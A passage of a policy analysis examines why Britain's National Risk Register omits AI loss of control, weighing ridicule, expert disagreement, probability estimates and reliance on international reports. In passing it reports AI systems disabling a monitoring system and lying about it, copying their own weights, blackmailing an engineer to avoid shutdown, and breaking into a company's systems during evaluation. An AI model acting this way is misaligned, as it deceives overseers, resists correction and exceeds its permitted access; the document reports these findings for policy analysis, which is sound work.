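There is a respectable case for caution. Local planners rely on the register when they prepare for floods and pandemics. If one entry looks like the plot of a film, they may doubt the judgement behind the others, and the government would find their trust hard to win back. Officials also hear many more odd ideas than they can investigate, and most turn out to be wrong, so some initial scepticism saves time.

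Fiction could also have made AI takeover seem more likely than it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who thought that a century of stories about robots has taught people to see takeover as a logical next step, and that public fear reflects this conditioning more than rational assessment.

But fiction could affect people's judgement either way. A vivid film might lead them to overrate a risk or to dismiss it as entertainment, and neither reaction is evidence of how likely the event is. How strange a risk seems depends mostly on what people have seen before, which is a poor guide to a new technology. Films have also depicted pandemics and accidental nuclear war, and the register includes both. Those risks do have more history behind them, since there have been real pandemics and nuclear false alarms. But officials could argue that there is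 less historical evidence for AI takeover without referring to fiction.

Researchers could test the worry about the register's authority by showing planners two versions, one with a loss-of-control entry and one without, and asking how much they trusted the section on floods. The nearest available evidence is about the general public. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed some participants headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but did not displace concern about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, which still worried participants much more. However, the experiments did not measure trust in whoever gave the warning, which is what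 an editor of the register would care about.

Much would depend on how the entry was worded. An entry about an AI agent that spreads between data centres and disrupts payments would look fairly similar to the cyber entries around it, whereas one about machines overthrowing humanity would stand out. The consultancy's advice to be boring seems sound, and the register's usual template would make it easy to follow.

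Some people who warn about AI takeover invite the comparison with science fiction that McCallum had tried to avoid. Fairfax, who thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, told peers that a superintelligent system would not let people pull the plug, and recommended the "wonderful film" *Ex Machina*, in which the AI prevents exactly that. The film illustrates his point but is not evidence for it. In the same debate Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, cited something officials could check, an experiment in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer after being told it would be shut down. Other accounts of the danger follow the government in distancing it from science fiction. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, a post by the blogger lovkush about a Lords debate, includes the assurance that many experts consider such scenarios possible, "not mere science fiction".

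Several peers in the January debate seemed to expect mockery, though peers who attend a debate on controlling AI are hardly typical of Parliament. Goldsmith said that the people giving these warnings "cannot be dismissed as Luddites or technophobes", and Baroness Browning said it was "not Luddite" to express such concerns. Nobody in the debate had called them Luddites. The Green peer Baroness Bennett came closest to attacking them when she professed "some scepticism" about human-level AI and then talked about power cuts and flood warnings.

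### Who actually gives this reason

Sunak, McCallum and Leong were all plainly concerned about how the warning would sound, but none of them said that this concern had stopped the government from listing the risk. Nathan and Hyams's two interviewees come closest to admitting it, because they described the reputational problem from their own experience, but that was the experience of being ignored when they tried to interest decision-makers. The broader claim that policymakers avoid the subject because of its associations comes from researchers, consultants and campaigners, who may be right but are describing other people's motives.

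The dates also count against ridicule as the main reason. Sunak named the risk fifteen months before the January 2025 edition of the register. By the time the July 2026 edition came out, an official who wanted an entry could have cited a former prime minister, a technology secretary, the head of MI5 and the loss-of-control scenarios in the technology department's own AI Risk Register. Colleagues would have found it hard to laugh at those sources, yet the new edition still had no known entry.

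Officials might still fear ridicule, though only for the specifics they would have to publish. A leader giving a speech can follow each warning with a reassurance, but an entry in the risk register usually includes a scenario, a likelihood and an estimate of deaths that critics can attack. A department might be willing to say that loss of control would be catastrophic yet unwilling to publish a number for it.

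Talking about the risk has become easier. In April 2026, members of a US congressional subcommittee aired their anxieties about AI at a roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential", according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Min's office (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that London politicians had formally recognised AI as a national and global security threat, and British ministers gave their own warnings later that year. If embarrassment kept loss of control out of the register, the next edition should be the first to include it.

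## Is disagreement among experts a good reason to leave the scenario out?

Expert disagreement is a good reason to publish a wide range of likelihoods for loss of control, or no figure at all, but a poor reason to leave the scenario out of the National Risk Register (NRR). Ministers mentioned the disagreement several times in the winter of 2025–26, but none of them gave it as the reason for the omission. The claim that it explains the omission is an inference from what they said about AI in general.

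### "Considerable debate and uncertainty"

In December 2025 a peer asked how the government had assessed the risks from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly all mental tasks. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 17 December. She said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around human-level AI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of developing them "must be taken seriously". She added that more capable AI might bring new risks that Britain had to prepare for, and that the AI Security Institute was gathering evidence, including on loss of control. She did not say how large the government thought the risks were.

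In her answer, she wanted people to take seriously the possibility that somebody will build such systems, not that people will lose control of them. On the same day, her colleague Kanishka Narayan answered a question about AI systems that may evade human control. He said that many experts took that possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention", and he did not mention a debate.

In the January 2026 debate on MI5's warning, Lord Leong said there was "considerable debate around the timelines" for human-level AI and superintelligence, and that some experts thought human-level AI could arrive by 2030, according to Hansard. He said that without a shared scientific understanding, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation".

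He used the phrase again on 3 February, when the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. The website Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which he said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it would emerge over the next couple of years, which went further than what he had said. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the House that most experts predicted 2040 to 2045, "if at all". Leong corrected neither of them. If a minister says only that experts disagree, listeners can choose whichever forecast they prefer.

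When Jarvis answered the question about the register later that month, he did not mention disagreement.

### The papers of October 2023

British officials had been describing the subject in a similar way since October 2023, when the government published two papers for its AI safety summit. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for one of them, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). *Future risks* describes a "loud and contentious debate" about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. It concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future systems "could pose an existential threat" if they are inadequately controlled or misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with human goals. It adds that many experts consider this very unlikely and see few plausible ways for it to happen.

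The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, says in its section on loss of control that the likelihood "remains controversial". Many experts thought it very low, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility. The section ends by calling this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Both papers carry a notice that they do not state government policy. In November, the UK government's (2023) summaries of the summit's discussions repeated the sentence about insufficient evidence almost word for word. They also said it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control.

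Two years later, ministers again answered that experts disagree but that nobody should dismiss the possibility. In 2023 officials had written mainly about whether the danger was real, but by the winter of 2025–26 the debate ministers described was mostly about whether and when superintelligence would arrive.

The 2023 sentence supports an entry in the register less than it may seem to, because there are many strange events that nobody can rule out. The older method paper for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) required a credible possibility, which takes some positive evidence. An official could therefore accept the 2023 sentence and still reject the scenario.

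But the same papers make it hard to argue for waiting until the experts agree. Officials wrote in the annex that the debate was "unlikely to be resolved soon", and in the main paper that the risks needed further research "regardless of likelihood". The government has used the disagreement as a reason to pay for research. That is sensible, but research does not replace an emergency plan if the emergency could come before the results.

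### What the experts disagree about

The debate among experts combines at least three questions: how soon AI will be capable enough to escape control, whether control would then fail, and how much harm would follow.

The experts consulted in 2023 gave dates for human-level AI from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Some thought more computing power and data would be enough, while others thought it would require new technical breakthroughs. They had no agreed definition, so they could still disagree about whether a system qualified after somebody had built it. Some of the doubts from that time now look weaker. Officials wrote in the main paper that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. Less than two years later, as Lord Clement-Jones told peers in the January debate, the AI company Anthropic detected a large cyber-espionage campaign that used AI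 agents.

According to the main paper, humans would lose control of a more capable AI system only if it had both a disposition to reduce their control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Experts disagree about whether a system would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, whether engineers can build a reliable off switch for it, and whether the dangerous abilities could appear without anyone designing them. Some researchers consider loss of control the default result of the way companies now develop AI. Others doubt that anyone can judge how plausible such scenarios are.

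The annex describes three routes to catastrophe. A misaligned system could pursue its goals and prevent people from switching it off. One company's model could come to run many important systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Or people could gradually come to depend on systems they don't understand. Emergency planners would need a different plan for each.

Moderate disagreements on each question multiply into a very large one about the overall probability. Suppose a worried expert gives a 40% chance that sufficiently capable AI appears within five years, a 20% chance that control then fails, and a 50% chance that the failure becomes a national emergency. The overall probability is 4%. A sceptic who gives 10%, 4% and 10% arrives at 0.04%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any single question, but by a factor of 100 overall. On the register's five-point scale for likelihood,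 4% would score 3 and 0.04% would score 1.

The dispute ministers mentioned most is not the most important one for the register. An AI agent could copy itself to outside servers and disrupt payments without being superintelligent. The government warns in its own annex that a focus on human-level AI "may not be productive", because a system can be dangerous while it is still worse than people at many tasks. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2045 could still want a plan for a less capable system that escapes in 2028.

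### What surveys have found

For several years, the best-known evidence of what AI researchers think was a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed gave outcomes as serious as extinction at least a 10% chance.

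These results show that the worry is common among people who build AI, but they don't help an emergency planner much. The question has no time limit and covers every cause, including a plague that terrorists designed with AI. The answers are also three years old. The survey was still the standard comparison in November 2026, when researchers put its question to 241 AI models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause, but their answers probably echo published polls of experts and so add little to them.

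A newer study is closer to what the register needs. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, participants with relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur by 2030. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included experts at the British institute now called AISI.

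Of the 24 risks, the closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which 125 of the experts counted as within their expertise. Saeri and colleagues report that these experts gave it, on average, a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The estimate was eight percentage points higher without new precautions, which implies about 17%. Both figures would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in the NRR.

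"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. That is far above the 1,000 deaths at which the register's top impact band begins, but far short of a takeover. Some participants may have had the financial threshold in mind, since $100 billion in losses is much easier to reach than a million deaths.

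There are good reasons to think the figures are too high. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, and the list includes exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster on that scale by 2030 seems implausible for each of these. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the percentages should not be added together because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

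Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe. In one tournament, the threshold was about 800 million deaths. The stricter definition explains part of the gap between the tournaments and the Delphi study, but nobody knows how much.

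Experts in the Delphi study also disagreed, most of all about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Misalignment was among the risks that divided them most, because there are no past cases to estimate a rate from. Some participants argued that today's AI has no goals of its own and that the harm comes from human values built into it. Others thought companies were not widely using adequate controls, even though researchers had already demonstrated deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

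### Putting the estimates on the register's scale

To compare a longer-term estimate with the register's scores, planners must convert it to a five-year period. The simplest way is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance over a period of T years is P, the chance over five years is

1 − (1 − P)^(5/T).

The AI Impacts median of 5% has no time limit, so anyone converting it to a five-year probability has to choose one. If the 5% is spread over 100 years, the five-year probability is 1 − 0.95^0.05, or about 0.26%, which falls in the register's second-lowest band. If it is spread over 20 years, the five-year probability is 1 − 0.95^0.25, or about 1.3%, which falls in the middle band.

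The table does the same for some estimates by well-known individuals, taken from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The list draws partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The people on it did not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe" or have the same period in mind.

| Estimate | Chance in five years if spread over 100 years | Score | Chance in five years if spread over 20 years | Score |
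|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist: under 0.01% | under 0.0005% | 1 | under 0.0025% | 1 |
| AI Impacts survey, median: 5% | 0.26% | 2 | 1.3% | 3 |
| AI Impacts survey, mean: 16.2% | 0.9% | 2 | 4.3% | 3 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist: 20% | 1.1% | 3 | 5.4% | 4 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher: 99.9% | 29% | 5 | 82% | 5 |

Experts do disagree, and their estimates cover the whole scale. But the extreme estimates come from individuals, while the middle rows represent more than a thousand researchers. The survey figures rise by only one point when the period shrinks from a century to 20 years.

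An estimate of 5% over a century implies roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, about 50 times the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000. Even the lowest tournament figure, 0.01% by 2030, is slightly above the threshold, though LeCun's estimate is below it. Officials could exclude the scenario as too unlikely only if they agreed with people about as sceptical as LeCun or believed that nearly all of the risk lies more than a few years away.

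The assumption of a constant rate hides that second possibility. The assumption works fairly well for floods, because next year's weather will be much like this year's. But the danger from AI depends on what AI can do, which changes quickly. If systems capable of escaping control are 20 years away, the chance in the next five years may be close to zero, however high it is later. If they arrive in 2028, most of the 5% could fall within the next five years, and the score would be 3 or on the border of 4. The same long-term estimate is therefore compatible with almost any score up to the border of 4.

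Assuming a constant rate also treats ignorance as if it were chance. A researcher who answers 5% may think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the pessimists are right about how AI works, in which case disaster is very likely, and that otherwise there is little to fear. She may not think the world faces a small danger each year. More research could greatly raise or lower her estimate, which it could not do for the roll of a fair die.

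The AI Impacts question is about extinction or something similarly permanent, while an entry in the register would probably describe an emergency from which the country recovers. Less severe failures should be more common than the worst ones. On the other hand, the 5% includes disasters that people cause deliberately with AI. The worked example gives a rough idea of the scale, but a department could not copy its result directly into the register.

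### Does a wide range justify no entry?

The NRR's confidence ratings and uncertainty lines can show a wide range of estimates. An entry for loss of control could have a dot at 2 or 3 and lines that run across most of the scale. It would look odd, but it would accurately reflect what the experts think.

Disagreement also does not make the best overall estimate low. In the earlier example, the worried expert says 4% and the sceptic says 0.04%. A planner who thinks the sceptic is nine times as likely to be right would combine them as 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 0.44%. That is more than ten times the sceptic's figure and would score 2. To get close to zero, the planner would have to be almost certain that the worried expert is wrong, and a government that speaks of "considerable debate" is not that certain.

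But averages like this can give a few alarmed people too much influence, since anyone who claims a large enough probability of a bizarre disaster could push it onto the list. Officials therefore have to judge whether the people giving high estimates have good reasons and relevant knowledge. The people giving high estimates for AI takeover include a substantial share of AI researchers and several of the field's most respected scientists, so officials can't dismiss them as a few cranks.

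Whether to prepare depends on costs as well as likelihood. Suppose a plan would cost £5 million to write and rehearse over five years, and would cut the damage from a £20 billion emergency by a tenth. It would save £2 billion if the emergency happened, so it would be worth the money at any likelihood above 0.25%. The sceptic, who puts the likelihood at 0.04%, would reasonably refuse to pay, but the worried expert and the planner who combined their views would both pay. These costs are invented, but they show that a planner can sometimes make a clear decision even when experts disagree by a factor of 100.

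Leong's warning about "overcorrecting against innovation" matters much more for regulation than for planning. If the government banned a type of AI that turned out to be harmless, the country could lose a great deal. An entry in the register doesn't ban anything, and its main drawbacks are that it takes officials' time and draws attention from other risks. Those drawbacks are small compared with the harm a mistaken law could do, so planning should need less agreement among experts than legislation does.

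### A number without a method

The best reply is that a number without a sound method behind it would mislead the people who use the register. A planner would see dots for a pandemic and for loss of control on the same chart, although the first is based on records of past outbreaks and models of how diseases spread, and the second would be based on opinions. She may miss the difference, or ignore the lines showing uncertainty. If she then moves money from floods to AI because the AI dot is higher, the false precision has done harm.

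Officials had similar worries in 2023. In the annex, they called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. They said surveys about AI used different questions and definitions, and could suffer from small samples, poor design and biased selection. The Delphi study partly supports these concerns. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below 10%.

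Officials may also have put loss of control "under review" because the evidence was weak, as the older NSRA method allowed. That would be a defensible decision, but no minister has given this as the reason.

Disagreement among experts is a convincing reason not to publish a precise score, but it doesn't justify leaving the scenario out, because planners draw conclusions from omissions too. Someone who finds 95 risks in the register, none of them an AI system out of control, may reasonably assume that the government thinks this very unlikely or not very harmful, though ministers have said neither. An unscored page, like the one for a conventional attack on Britain, could explain that experts disagree and would mislead fewer people than omitting the scenario does.

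Officials have already described AI scenarios without agreeing on probabilities. The 2023 annex contains five scenarios for 2030, written with the help of more than 30 experts and several departments. In one, AI agents hijack data and computing resources to reach their goals. In another, a company releases a system that may be able to get around its safety controls, and evaluators can't tell whether it is concealing things. The authors stress that these are not predictions and say that policymakers can use them to test possible responses. Emergency planners could use a takeover scenario in the same way.

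The experts consulted for the annex also agreed to some extent on which abilities would be most worrying, though they disagreed about when or whether AI would have them. These included an AI's ability to evade shutdown, copy itself between computers, improve itself and behave differently when tested. A register entry could use these abilities as warning signs. Planners don't need to know how likely a takeover is to decide how they would respond if a company reported one of these signs.

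If the government wants a number, it could also get a better one than the surveys provide. It could ask about a single scenario over exactly five years, separate the arrival of capable AI from the failure of control, and include sceptics and forecasters with good records alongside AI specialists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends a similar exercise for part of the problem, estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of control is to succeed. Saeri and colleagues suggest structured collaborations between people who disagree, which might at least reveal what evidence would change their minds.

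In the exchange of 3 February, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked whether the government would set up a commission or working group of experts to investigate what rapid progress towards superintelligence could mean. Leong replied that AISI was already testing models for self-replication and deception, but did not say whether the government would set up the group. Such tests help establish what AI systems can do, but not how likely it is that control will fail outside the laboratory or how much damage would follow.

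## Why do governments point to international scientific reports instead?

By citing scientific reviews, ministers can treat loss of control as a serious subject without saying how likely or how damaging it would be for Britain. That is probably much of the reviews' appeal, but it is an inference. No minister has publicly given an international report as the reason the National Risk Register (NRR) has no entry for loss of control, and Jarvis did not mention one when Parliament asked him about the omission. Ministers answered a series of questions about how the government had assessed the risk by describing efforts to gather evidence.

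### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The best-known review is the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British government then commissioned it, according to a press release from the office of its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished the second as *Second key update* (2025).

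A team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities and research organisations, writes the text, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior scientists, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a panel of advisers nominated by governments. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser. The list of countries includes China but not the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models.

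The advisers give technical comments, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The report does not recommend specific policies or endorse any approach to regulation, and it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. These limits help governments that disagree about regulation to back the same document. They also mean Britain can't expect the writers to tell it whether loss of control belongs in its risk register.

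### What the editions say about loss of control

The reports' account of how likely loss of control is has changed very little. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious" and warns that expert opinion cannot replace research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides experts into those who find loss of control implausible, those who think it likely, and those who give it a modest chance but worry about its severity. The 2026 edition describes a similar split and attributes it to disagreements about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

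The reports' findings on capabilities have changed more. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that an AI system would need abilities "significantly surpassing those of current systems" to undermine human control, and that progress towards them since May 2024 had been modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concluded that current systems lacked these abilities, but added that the systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

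The evidence came mostly from laboratories. In one study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. A model in the same study copied to new servers what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, and agents lost track of long tasks.

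An official preparing the July 2026 register could fairly have cited this finding as a reason to wait, but it is a weak reason to leave the risk off, because the register looks five years ahead for accidents and the finding covers only systems that existed by the end of 2025. According to the same edition, the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would increase about 380-fold in five years. Agents that could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks would then manage tasks that take a person nearly five working weeks. The trend might not last, and an escaping system would need other abilities too.

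Both full editions also say that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". A minister who cites the report as a reason to wait for more evidence therefore overlooks one of its main points on the subject.

### What later reviews added in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, sets out priorities for safety research. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, also say that it is not a policy document. It describes loss-of-control risk assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The contributors think researchers can make it more concrete by measuring AI systems' ability to do particular things, such as copy themselves or resist shutdown, under stated conditions. They also want clear red lines for those abilities.

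The Singapore document repeats that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, citing the International AI Safety Report. That report covers evidence published before December 2025, so the July document was not presenting a new finding. Elsewhere the contributors sound more worried. They describe AI agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and report credible fears among scientists that some systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

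The UN General Assembly established its own panel of 40 experts in August 2025, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, two weeks before the new register. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

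In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had listed much the same conditions seven months earlier.

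People stopped the incident, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will be able to control future systems. Two days later, Bengio went further, speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the council's members that they faced "an unprecedented threat". The panel's findings came too late for the July register, but they would make it harder to leave loss of control out of another edition on the ground that it is only theoretical.

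### The "evidence base" answers

British ministers have used their own AI Security Institute (AISI) in a similar way. In November 2025 Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government had "conducted a risk assessment" of what superintelligent AI could mean for national security. Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI's role was "to build an evidence base on these risks", so that the government could understand their security implications. She named loss of control among the risks AISI studies.

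Lloyd and Narayan both used the phrase again in their answers of 17 December, although Narayan was asked about reducing the risk, not measuring it. He said that AISI was tracking the relevant capabilities and that the Alignment Project was funding research, but he did not say how much evidence the government would need before making its own judgement.

In February 2026 an MP asked how the technology department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously, then discussed AISI's research. The International AI Safety Report, which he had helped launch in India that month, contained a definition.

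Ministers and parliamentary staff have used the international report mostly as background. When the 2025 edition was ready, Kyle sent the chair of the Commons science committee a copy and a letter that began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth (Kyle, 2025). The House of Lords Library relied heavily on the same edition to brief peers on the likelihood of loss of control before the January 2026 debate. Its briefing summarised international disagreement on the question and gave no British estimate.

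Lord Tarassenko tried to use the report to obtain a British commission. According to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary exchanges, he opened his request on 3 February by citing the new edition, published that day, and its finding that AI was improving faster than expected. Leong answered by pointing to AISI's tests.

On 25 February, the day Jarvis replied about the register, Narayan gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. In the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he cites the launch of the report as proof of Britain's continuing role in international work on AI safety. He also welcomes a shift in the international conversation away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms that people experience now. The report had moved in the opposite direction, as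 its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks, including loss of control.

### Why this suits ministers

Suppose a minister publishes a likelihood score of 2 for loss of control. Critics will say she underestimated the danger if an AI system escapes the next year, or that she frightened people needlessly if nothing happens. She avoids both complaints by citing a report from more than 100 experts. If the report is wrong, she shares the blame with them and with the governments that backed it. The report also has more authority than a British department alone, since a document with Chinese, Indian and French advisers is hard to dismiss as a British overreaction.

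Citing an evidence base also postpones the awkward decision, because there is always more evidence to collect. This may not be deliberate. The repeated sentence about AISI looks like standard text, as much of Jarvis's answer was, and an official with no national assessment to quote would naturally describe the institute that does the research.

### What a review of evidence leaves out

An international review can supply some of what a register entry needs, but not the parts that commit a government to anything.

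| A register entry needs | *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides |
|---|---|
| A definition | A definition that planners could use |
| A scenario set in Britain | General conditions for losing control |
| A likelihood over five years | Reasons why experts disagree, but no probability |
| An impact score | Outcomes as severe as extinction, but no scale of deaths or costs |
| A lead department | Nothing |
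| A response plan | Research on safeguards and a general section on resilience |

The gaps are not faults in the report, which warns that risks may take different forms in different countries because infrastructure, institutions and the use of AI vary. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the report should help policymakers and others shape national strategies. Bengio made a similar point in an interview at the launch, published as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, when he said the next step was up to policymakers.

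Britain already divides the work this way for climate change. It relies on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for much of the science, and the panel does not prescribe policy either. But the Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to report to Parliament on climate risks to the United Kingdom at least every five years. No similar law requires a national assessment of loss of control.

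### Is Britain citing itself?

A minister who cites both AISI and the *International AI Safety Report* is citing two sources that overlap to some extent. The report's 2026 edition lists 14 people in its secretariat, nine at AISI and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Crown owns the copyright, Narayan wrote one of the forewords, and the section on loss of control includes AISI's results on self-replication. The British government first published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on its own website, as an "independent report".

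The overlap is mainly administrative, though. None of the listed writers gives AISI as an employer, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. There is no sign that British officials softened the findings on loss of control. AISI itself warned in December 2025 of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A peer read out that passage in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. Westminster Brief also reports that when another peer raised the same warning, a minister called AISI's research "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously".

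Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore document's steering committee. Many other experts worked on each, but because of this overlap a government should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

### The case for relying on shared science

A small risk team could not repeat this work. The 2026 edition is 220 pages long, and its section on loss of control alone cites more than 60 works. Many of the experiments require access to advanced models and people who know how to test them. If every country did its own review, most would do it badly, and the same few specialists would spend their time answering similar questions from dozens of governments.

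A common baseline would also help in an emergency. An AI agent that copied itself between data centres could cross several borders within hours, and officials would lose time if each country defined loss of control differently. The report gives rivals such as Britain and China a shared vocabulary, which would be hard to negotiate during a crisis.

These are good reasons to use international science in a national assessment, but a government still needs its own assessment. A British department could take the definition and the warning signs from the report and ask AISI to keep them up to date. It could then work on the questions that no international panel will answer for it: which British hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI agents, who has the authority to disconnect them, and how long those services could run without them.

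## Do officials fear that naming the risk would feed industry hype?

No British or American official has publicly given industry hype as a reason for leaving loss of control out of a risk register. American leaders have cited hype to discount the danger in general, and President Trump called it a "hoax". In Britain, the head of MI5 came closest when he said he would choose his words carefully because of "hype and scare-mongering", but he was raising the risk, not explaining why a register left it out.

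People who complain about hype may be making any of three arguments. Some say that talk of takeover advertises the product by making it seem powerful enough to be worth buying. Others say it distracts governments from the harm AI is doing now. A third group says it helps large companies win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. The first argument is a reason for officials to trust the companies less. The second is a reason to spend less time on the risk, even if the companies are sincere. Someone who makes the third may think the danger is real and object only to the proposed rules.

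### What the Lords committee decided

The best-known British statement of the distraction argument is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024). The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and looked mainly at the next three years. It concluded that concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It also thought the government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety, and wanted more focus on commercial opportunities and near-term problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

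The chapter behind that summary is more cautious. The committee found it almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. But it accepted a "remote chance" of one, a phrase British intelligence analysts use for probabilities of up to about 5%.

Testimony from two of its witnesses also counts against the idea that companies invent the danger to sell AI. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, an academic at the University of California, Berkeley, was more worried. He thought language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that.

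The committee treated catastrophic risks separately, defining them as events that might kill more than 1,000 people or cost more than £10 billion, which is roughly where the register's top impact band begins. It thought these events were unlikely within three years but refused to rule them out, and called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". One of its examples was an AI agent that can improve and copy itself, break into computers and use payment systems. A register entry on a severe but recoverable loss of control would describe something very similar, so an official could not fairly cite the committee as a reason to omit the entry. The committee even asked the government to publish a register of AI risks, preferably aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

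### How the government replied

The technology secretary, Donelan (2024), sent the government's response on 17 April. She neither accepted nor rejected the judgement that existential risk was exaggerated, and she did not mention hype. She wrote that the government took catastrophic risks very seriously and that its AI Risk Register covered both these and immediate risks. Officials were working with the Cabinet Office to keep the register "consistent with" the NSRA. She also listed loss of control among the first subjects the AI Safety Institute would study. She did not agree to the request to publish the register.

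The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell (2024), wrote back that she was pleased the government agreed with "our assessment of the stakes". Donelan had not endorsed the committee's view of existential risk, though readers could take Stowell's phrase to include it.

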